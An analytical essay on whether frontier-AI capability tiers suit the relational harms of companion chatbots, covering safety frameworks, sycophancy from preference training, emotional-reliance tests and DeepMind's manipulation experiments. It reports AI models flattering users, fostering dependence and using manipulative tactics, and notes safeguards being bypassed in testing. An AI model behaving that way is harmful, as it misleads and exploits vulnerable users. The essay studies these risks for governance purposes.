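# Do dangerous-capability tiers fit the relational harms of companion chatbots?

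## How capability tiers work and what relational harm means

A capability tier is a class of AI models defined by what they can do, with safeguards or legal duties attached. AI companies began publishing tier schemes in September 2023. They worried mainly that a very capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack critical computer systems, or speed up AI research faster than people could keep it under control. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, comfort or romance, have since raised a different concern. Some users come to depend on them, and some have sunk deeper into delusions or suicidal thoughts while talking to them. Some of these chatbots ran on models that were far from the most powerful of their day. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about whether tiers designed around weapons and cyberattacks can also cover these harms.

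### The anatomy of a tier

Biological weapons are the simplest example. A company starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might do the harm and what currently stops them. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) wants to create a known biological or chemical threat but cannot do it without help.

The company then works out which capabilities a model would need for the scenario to happen. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for that harm to occur. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two biological thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could have given them. It reaches the upper one, "Critical",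 if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could run the whole production process through laboratory equipment without human intervention.

Next, evaluators test the model for parts of the ability, since nobody can run the scenario itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, asks them to troubleshoot failed laboratory experiments and compares their advice with that of human experts. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, a model first beat the experts at this in mid-2024, and every leading model did by the time of the report. Good advice alone doesn't produce a weapon, but the institute has also run internal studies that come closer to what the threshold describes, in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Google adds a margin for error by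 setting "alert thresholds", which a model should trigger before it can reach the real threshold between two rounds of testing.

Once a model reaches the threshold, the company's own rules require safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get out of it, through refusal training, monitoring, account bans and identity checks. Reviewers then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. However, between two systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to extract answers on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

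Tiers can affect how a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that in September 2026 the company placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time and attached stronger safeguards to the release. But the details of the tiers keep changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been imaginary.

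Google deems a model that reaches no threshold an acceptable risk for further development and release, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms the tiers cover. Such a model could still pose other risks, which Google addresses in other policies.

### Company frameworks, compute thresholds and licences

Most large developers use some version of this scheme. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. Anthropic's policy was the first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version paired capability levels with required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if the protections were not ready in time. Anthropic overhauled the policy in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy*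 (2026), centres on published risk reports and a safety roadmap, with notes on the old levels in an appendix.

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since built on them. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Under the measure quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies that sign must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address both regimes.

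A legislature also has to settle which developers owe these duties before anyone has tested a model, and a compute threshold lets it do so. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is advanced enough to carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The developer may contest this presumption, and the European Commission may designate models that fall below the threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The state's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

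Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability. A developer can estimate it before training the model, but it doesn't measure how people use the model. A firm that runs a companion app on a small model may never come near either threshold.

Under a licensing system, a seller needs permission before putting a product on the market, as with a new medicine. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's law require developers above the threshold to assess, document and report, but not to get a permit before release. A licence also need not depend on capability. The licensing body could instead consider who the product is for, what its maker claims about it, and what evidence there is that it does no harm.

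### Companion chatbots and relational harm

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that a company builds or markets for a continuing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Well-known examples are Replika, Nomi, Chai and Character.AI. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) explains that providers create these products by retraining a large language model or giving it standing instructions, which produces a persona with a stable character that expresses affection and remembers personal details. Many providers add an avatar, a voice, romantic or sexual features, or unprompted messages. The company that trained the underlying model (the model developer) is often not the company that offers the chatbot to the public (the app provider).

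General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are meant for many tasks, but people also use them for company, which blurs the line between them and companion chatbots. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, concluded that this distinction is of little use for policy. Its *AI Chatbots* (2026) traces the risks to the underlying technology and to design features found in both kinds of product.

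Relational harm is harm that arises from the continuing relationship between a user and a chatbot rather than from a single forbidden output. Instructions for growing a pathogen are dangerous regardless of who reads them or what came before. A message assuring a user that the chatbot understands her better than her friends do is not dangerous on its own, but it might be if she receives it every night for a year. Fraser and colleagues distinguish content-based measures, which limit particular harmful outputs, from relational measures, which address the dynamics between user and chatbot. The risks they list include dependency by design, the reinforcement of harmful ideas and the gradual displacement of human relationships. In actual cases, the two kinds of harm often occur together, as when a chatbot gives details of a suicide method to someone who has confided in it for months.

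Emotional dependence is one relational harm. It means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that damages their wellbeing or relationships with other people. The definition needs both conditions because many people rely on a chatbot without meeting either. Fraser and colleagues review research in which users know they are talking to software and the chatbot often supplements human company rather than replacing it.

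There are signs that some users meet the conditions. The AI Security Institute tracked an online forum for Character.AI users, which has about 2.5 million members, during interruptions of the service. During one outage, the rate of posting rose to more than 30 times the average. Many posts described anxiety, low mood, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected duties. This evidence is only suggestive, because upset people post more than others, any popular service draws complaints when it breaks down, and the symptoms are self-reported. The posts show that some users of companion chatbots report something like withdrawal, but they don't establish whether a clinician would agree or how common such reactions are.

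### How many people use chatbots this way

The best recent American figures come from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Emotional uses are much rarer. In *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), 10% of adults report ever using a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. That 4% is roughly ten million people. The same person could say yes to both questions, so the two figures should not be added. The 14% that JCOTS gives for the combination appears to be such a sum.

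Younger adults are much more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support and companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship, the shares are 7% and 1%.

British figures look far higher. In a survey of 2,028 people by the AI Security Institute, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap, because the institute's category combines companionship, emotional support and social interaction. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) puts the share at 31%, but that is a share of regular users, not of all adults, and it includes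 people who ask for help with a decision. The AI Security Institute's weekly and daily figures are more relevant to dependence than its yearly figure.

Most of this use is probably on general-purpose chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer use Character.AI. The Oxford researchers also found that only a small minority use companion apps. A rule that covers only products marketed as companions would therefore miss many people who use a chatbot as a companion.

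### Sycophancy, and how training produces it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Warmth alone is not sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot praises a bad business plan, or agrees with a user's delusion that the neighbours are sending coded signals.

A chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further on human approval. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, which assigns each reply a score *r* such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. The formula uses only the rater's choice, not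 whether they chose A because it was true or because it was pleasant to read. Suppose that between two replies of otherwise equal quality, raters pick the more agreeable one 55% of the time. Agreeableness is then worth about 0.2 points of score. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score will give the agreeable reply every time the choice is otherwise even, rather than 55% of the time. Developers counter this by penalising large departures from the original model and instructing raters to mark down flattery, so training encourages sycophancy but does not make it inevitable. This effect is likely to be stronger where the approval comes from users themselves, who are then grading replies about their own lives.

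### Capability, propensity and setting

Sycophancy is a propensity, something a model tends to do unprompted. A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to elicit it. Nearly any modern chatbot can write a flattering paragraph on request, but this has no bearing on how often it flatters people who didn't ask. The setting is separate from both, because the same model can run behind a tax-help page or behind a persona that has a name and a long memory and often sends messages at bedtime.

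Google lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (roughly, what a model's surroundings allow it to do) as separate factors to consider when identifying risks. For weapons, capability matters most because a malicious user supplies the intent and will try to get around any tendency the model has to refuse, so the prudent approach is to assess the worst the model could do. Companion chatbots usually involve no malicious user. The person at risk is the user, who wants comfort, and the risk depends on how the model behaves towards them over hundreds of ordinary conversations.

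Tiers assume that harm rises with technical power, or at least that severe harm requires a certain amount of it. Otherwise it would make no sense to clear every model below the lowest threshold. The assumption is very plausible for making a pathogen but may fail for relational harm. The AI Security Institute's experiments on political persuasion provide evidence on both sides. Larger models shifted people's attitudes more, but training aimed at persuasion had a greater effect than size, and with it small open models could rival much larger ones. These findings apply only loosely to relational harm, because changing someone's mind about a policy in one conversation is different from becoming their closest confidant.

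It is hard to set a capability threshold for relational harm. This approach requires identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to make a lonely person dependent on it. Plausibly, the model must be able to hold a friendly conversation and remember what the user said last week. A threshold set at that level would cover almost every chatbot on the market, but a higher one would miss models that already have every capability the harm requires.

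## The case for keeping relational harms out of capability tiers

OpenAI once had tiers for persuasion, a risk closely related to relational harm, but dropped them in 2025. Its reasons make up most of the case for keeping capability tiers narrow. People who hold this view can still think emotional dependence is a serious problem, but they argue that a system designed to stop mass-casualty events is the wrong tool for it, and that companies will protect users better with ordinary safety tests and quick fixes to a model's behaviour.

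### How persuasion left the tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models on persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. It compared each model's persuasiveness with that of humans, because a model can produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost. A "low" model could write something as convincing as a poor article. A "medium" one could match a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. A "high" model could match someone able to change the direction of a whole country, and a "critical" one could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored medium or lower when tested with safeguards in place.

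These grades had little to do with companionship. OpenAI's examples of the danger were biased journalism, scams, swayed elections and stolen secrets, all cases in which somebody uses the model to influence other people. A chatbot that a lonely user can't do without might have scored "low" on this scale, so removing persuasion took away less protection against relational harm than it may seem.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories and didn't keep it even as a "research category", its label for risks that need more study before they can have thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the new framework, OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Many of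 the problems need solutions at the level of society, and persuasion does not fit the criteria for a tracked category. In the same passage, OpenAI said it would keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional wellbeing. OpenAI was therefore aware of relational harm and chose to study it outside the tiers.

### The five criteria, applied to emotional dependence

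Under the 2025 framework, a risk gets a tracked category if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI did not apply these criteria one by one to persuasion, but it defines them specifically enough to apply to emotional dependence.

For a risk to be plausible, there must be a causal path from the capability to a severe harm, and frontier AI must be what enables it. It is easy to imagine such a path for a single user who withdraws from friends, confides only in a chatbot, and gets bad answers in a crisis. The second condition is harder to meet. If an app running on a modest model can do the same damage, the harm doesn't depend on the most advanced models.

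OpenAI counts a risk as measurable only if it can evaluate capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It now tests for emotional reliance, but it grades the chatbot's replies and doesn't measure whether anyone became dependent. Its method for the tracked categories would also suit dependence poorly. For weapons, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. Doing the same for dependence would show only that the model can act clingy when told to.

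Severity is the hardest criterion for relational harms to meet. OpenAI's 2025 wording defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Relational harms affect people one at a time. The wording doesn't rule out adding up many separate cases, but someone would still have to set out a credible route to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and for emotional dependence that route remains speculative.

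An outcome is net new if nobody could have brought it about without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. Replika had been on the market since 2017, and by 2021 some of its users were deeply attached to it. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if it was out of reach "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A patient confidant that costs almost nothing and is available to hundreds of millions of people at once could well qualify.

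The last criterion covers harms that leave no time to react. A released pathogen spreads whatever the developer does next, whereas dependence usually builds over weeks or months, during which the developer can retrain the model or change its instructions. A suicide is irremediable, but the criterion applies to the severe harm as a whole, which OpenAI defines as involving thousands of people. A company that watched its own data should have many chances to step in before the harm reached that scale.

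A risk has to meet all five criteria, so failing the severity criterion is enough to exclude emotional dependence. But OpenAI wrote the criteria, drawing partly on Meta's framework, and a risk that fails them may still be large. The right criteria depend on what a company wants to use its tiers for.

### What a narrow list is good for

OpenAI set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it left smaller harms to the rest of its safety work. This argument is strongest if attention is scarce, and the events of August 2026 suggest that it is. One unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there were early signs that another, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026),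 the company paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which now adds roughly 20% to the computing required for the activity it covers.

A company can sustain this kind of response only if it is rare. Every release would cross a dependence threshold low enough to cover companion apps. The company would then have to treat every model as an emergency or, more likely, stop taking the threshold seriously. Something similar happened to OpenAI's "low" and "medium" grades of 2023, which the company dropped because they played no practical part in its decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted their removal but conceded that every decent model would by then be at least "medium".

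The safeguards that come with a tier also do little for a dependent user, because encrypted weights, identity checks and account bans keep out thieves and attackers. Changing how the chatbot behaves would help. That takes further training, which a company can do at any time, whatever tier the model is in.

I find the point about safeguards the most convincing of these, because it would hold even for a company with unlimited time and money.

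### Manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework

Europe's code of practice requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI needed a category for it again when it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

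The lower number matters less for relational harm than it appears to, because it applies to a "single incident". Fifty suicides in fifty households would presumably count as fifty incidents. It is less clear how OpenAI would count them if one faulty chatbot update had contributed to them all.

OpenAI describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. That description fits organized propaganda much better than a chatbot that became too agreeable in training, where there may be no strategist. A company that deliberately designed its chatbot to keep lonely people talking would be a closer match. OpenAI's framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring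 after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind, however, has set a capability threshold for manipulation.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for influence operations, which show up as patterns across many accounts and are hard to see in a laboratory. It also makes sense for dependence, since no one has used a model for six months before its release. But monitoring detects a harm only after someone has suffered it. The usual remedy, banning accounts, can be used against a propaganda campaign but works badly for dependent users, who have broken no rule and may be afraid of losing their accounts.

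None of this replaced the older tiers. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and presented the new document as an application of that framework to specific legal duties. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework because of cyber capabilities and the alignment of its models, and did not mention relational harm. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, are still biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion, removed a year and a half earlier, is not among them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day after the system card, described the release stage in terms of protection against misuse and misalignment.

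### The separate track

Meanwhile, OpenAI expanded its work on relational harm outside its capability tiers. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) announced that the company was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to its baseline safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence as defined earlier. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment, and warned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are rare.

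To build the test, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad replies and reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts. It then collected difficult conversations, including ones that its existing models handled badly, and had another language model grade the answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results. ChatGPT's default model from August 2025 gave an acceptable reply in 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases, and the version released on October 3 did so in 97.6%. The score on the mental health cases rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use.

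For the argument about tiers, the speed of the fix matters more than the exact scores. OpenAI found a problem in a model already on the market and, at least by its own measure, trained much of it away within weeks, without any finding that the model had crossed a threshold. The size of the improvement is less certain, because OpenAI wrote the guide and used it for both training and grading. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on 507 responses found 42% fewer undesirable answers about emotional reliance. That is a solid gain, but far smaller than the automated scores suggest, even allowing for the different baseline model. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing if half the answers were bad.

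The track has grown since then. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice risk that emerges gradually from small cues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users with mental health problems try to draw out bad replies, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) adds a benchmark called MentalHealthBench. Both documents list these tests under "Health", separate from the assessment of dangerous capabilities.

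Anthropic similarly addresses catastrophic risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy and covers users' wellbeing separately in the system cards it publishes with new models.

Some outside evidence suggests that models have improved under this arrangement. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published an evaluation based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released since May 2024. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut situations, such as creative writing or roleplay about suicide. The evaluation shows that models can get better at responding to crises without a tier. It covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, so it is only indirect evidence about dependence, and it doesn't establish whether the companies' own tests caused the improvement.

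### What the critics objected to

Press coverage of the 2025 change quoted experts with varied reactions. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes comments from Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who mostly described the change. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its rules on model use, and said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive.

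Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. This is arguably the most important objection for companion chatbots, although Adler did not raise it with them in mind. Under the April 2025 text, a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have jumped. That is reasonable for weapons, because a little extra training on tone won't teach a model virology, but it can make a chatbot sycophantic, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew that same month. Defenders of narrow tiers can accept all of this as a good reason to run behavioural tests on every update, since a capability test would probably have missed the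 sycophancy anyway.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, came closest to discussing relational harm. She told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, since persuasion might be "existentially dangerous to individuals" such as children or people who know little about AI. That seems to describe the risk correctly, but it may not justify a tier, because a company assigns a tier to a model without regard to who will talk to it. In the same article, an AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended OpenAI, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

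Mowshowitz raised the most fundamental objection, which was to the last of the five criteria. He accepted that a company can reasonably leave out harms it can still deal with after they start, but he worried that strong persuasion might not be one of them, because the people who would have to stop it "would be persuaded not to". He also thought that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become problems, and that OpenAI was treating persuasion as mundane and reversible because it had been so until then.

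Mowshowitz was writing about very persuasive future models, but a weaker version of his point applies to companions today. Someone who depends on a chatbot may not want help, and may defend it against anyone who offers some. The distress that Character.AI users reported during outages suggests that even a well-meant interruption can hurt. But the user's family, the user's doctor and the company are not under the chatbot's influence, and the company can retrain the model without the user's permission. In the scenario Mowshowitz fears, the model also persuades the people in charge. His argument is therefore a good reason for OpenAI to keep measuring persuasion, but a weaker reason to put emotional dependence in the same category as pathogens.

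### Whether the separate track can stop a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

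OpenAI has published no comparable rule for its tests of emotional reliance. Its system card for GPT-5.1 describes them as part of the safety review before release, so reviewers should at least see the scores. But in the addendum that introduced the tests, OpenAI set no pass mark and did not state what happens if a model does badly. It first ran them on the August 2025 model weeks after releasing it.

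The tiers are not strictly binding, though. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the advisory group, and the company may, under several conditions, relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, concluded that the 2025 text "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Who does the assessing is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which the company denies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Anthropic once promised to pause if its protections were not ready, but has since moved towards publishing risk reports.

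Even so, OpenAI delayed valuable work when Astra approached a Critical threshold, and nothing in the published record shows that a low score for emotional reliance has led to a similar delay. A California law adds to this difference by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, which contains no commitment on emotional reliance. OpenAI could therefore drop its tests for emotional reliance without breaking a commitment that this law enforces.

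Keeping the tiers narrow doesn't require this weakness. OpenAI could leave its tiers as they are and publish a minimum score for emotional reliance that a model or update must meet before release. Choosing that score would be difficult when clinicians disagree on a quarter of the answers. But OpenAI already makes harder judgements about biology, where it can't test the scenario it is worried about.

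## The case for adding manipulation and public mental health to capability tiers

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tiers, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's code of practice, published that July, lists public mental health among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should consider. Neither text seems to have been written with companion chatbots in mind. But supporters of wider tiers can argue that much of the wording already exists, and that a risk inside the tiers can delay a release, while OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance apparently can't.

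### Google's manipulation threshold, phrase by phrase

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and Google kept it in version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and if additional harm "at severe scale" can reasonably be expected as a result.

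A companion app easily meets the condition about interactions, since conversation is the whole product. It may also change behaviour substantially, as when a user stops seeing friends and spends every evening with the chatbot. "Systematically" is harder to satisfy, because it seems to mean that the model can reliably change many people, and serious dependence seems to affect a minority of users. Google gives no number for "substantially" or "systematically". The framework also doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, so Google could add companionship to them without changing the definition.

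Google counts harm as "additional" if it exceeds what would happen in a world without generative AI. This test is easier to meet than OpenAI's requirement that a harm be new to frontier AI, because a harm counts even if an older or weaker chatbot could cause it. But that advantage may disappear when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it can then take into account what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk. Many modestly capable models can keep a lonely person company, so this reasoning would often favour release.

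The framework doesn't quantify "severe scale" either, and Google, like OpenAI, doesn't say whether many smaller harms could add up to it.

The biggest obstacle is that Google places its harmful manipulation threshold under misuse risks, and it defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. A companion app that works as its maker intended has no obvious threat actor.

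Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It accepts that harm from manipulation unfolds relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI treated slowness as a reason to leave a risk out of its tiers, but Google kept manipulation in and concluded only that very costly protection of the model's weights wasn't worthwhile.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). It set none for manipulation, although it may add more levels. A tracked level would suit relational harm much better than the existing threshold because it wouldn't require evidence of harm at severe scale. Google also promises to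 apply safeguards proportionately at these levels, which partly answers the worry that a longer list of risks would turn every release into an emergency.

### What DeepMind's experiments measured

DeepMind has tried to measure AI manipulation of people. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India).

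Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100 on a question such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others talked for at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal of persuading them and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The rest talked with a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and made small decisions that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment.

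Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the participant moved at least halfway from their starting point to the extreme they already leaned towards. They counted it as flipped if the participant crossed the midpoint to the side that the cards or the model favoured. The results are odds ratios, which compare each version of the model with the cards. A ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. In finance, 17% of the people who read cards strengthened their belief, compared with 49% of those who talked to the model with manipulative instructions. The odds were about 0.20 for the cards and 0.96 for the model, a ratio of 4.76.

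In each cell of the table, the first number is for the model given manipulative instructions and the second is for the model given only a goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
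| Gave up or staked bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In finance and policy, the effects on belief are too large to be chance, as are the effects on petitions and on investing the bonus. The differences in donations, requests for financial advice and all the health decisions could be chance. The cards were also one-sided, so the ratios show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, but they don't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues accept that people in the finance studies may have changed their minds partly because talking to the model helped them understand the funds.

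The health results were weak, and the model with only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. This was partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from focus groups, and they strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the people who read them. Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health made the conversations dull, since participants found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health than on other subjects. These results don't reassure me much about companion chatbots.

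 The participants were choosing between supplements, and a company that sells a companion has every reason to make it less dull.

The studies also separate efficacy (how often the model changed people's views or choices) from propensity (how often it used manipulative tactics). To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model given manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. But using more manipulation wasn't reliably more effective, and the two versions didn't differ significantly in nine of the twelve comparisons in the table. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while sowing doubt about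 the people and institutions around the user correlated with more. These correlations are tentative, because the researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, and the language model that identified the tactics was right only 57% of the time on hard cases.

A tier therefore needs more than one measure. A threshold based on efficacy could miss a model that often uses manipulative tactics without success, and a count of tactics could miss one that persuades people without them. Propensity seems the more useful measure for companion chatbots, which may manipulate people without anyone having asked them to. In the test closest to ordinary use, the model only had to help simulated users reach a decision, and tactics appeared in 1.9% of its replies. At that rate, someone who received a hundred replies a day would see about two manipulative ones. It is unknown whether the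 rate would be similar in a conversation about loneliness, and the eight tactics don't include flattery.

Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance as contexts that others may need to study. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Such experiments can only go so far, because researchers can't set out to make a lonely participant dependent. Still, the studies weaken the claim that manipulation is too vague to test before release. They show that a developer can measure it in people, at least over a single session and on subjects where little is at stake for the participants.

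### Public mental health in the EU code

The EU's code is broader than Google's threshold. Developers can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text, the only official version.

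Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code's description of manipulation resembles the one OpenAI later adopted and fits an agreeable chatbot just as badly, because it focuses on targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". But it also mentions personalised influence over many exchanges, which is closer to what a companion chatbot can do.

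Public mental health offers a more promising route. Besides assessing the four fixed risks, a signatory has to look for others. It lists candidates, using examples in the code that include public mental health, and then examines the nature and sources of each. Possible sources include the model's propensities, the vulnerability of the social environment, and the number of users, including those who reach the model through another company's app. A developer that followed these instructions conscientiously would find it hard to leave emotional dependence off its first list.

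Even a listed risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the code, wide reach is only a contributing characteristic, so a risk that isn't specific to such capabilities doesn't qualify, however many users the model has.

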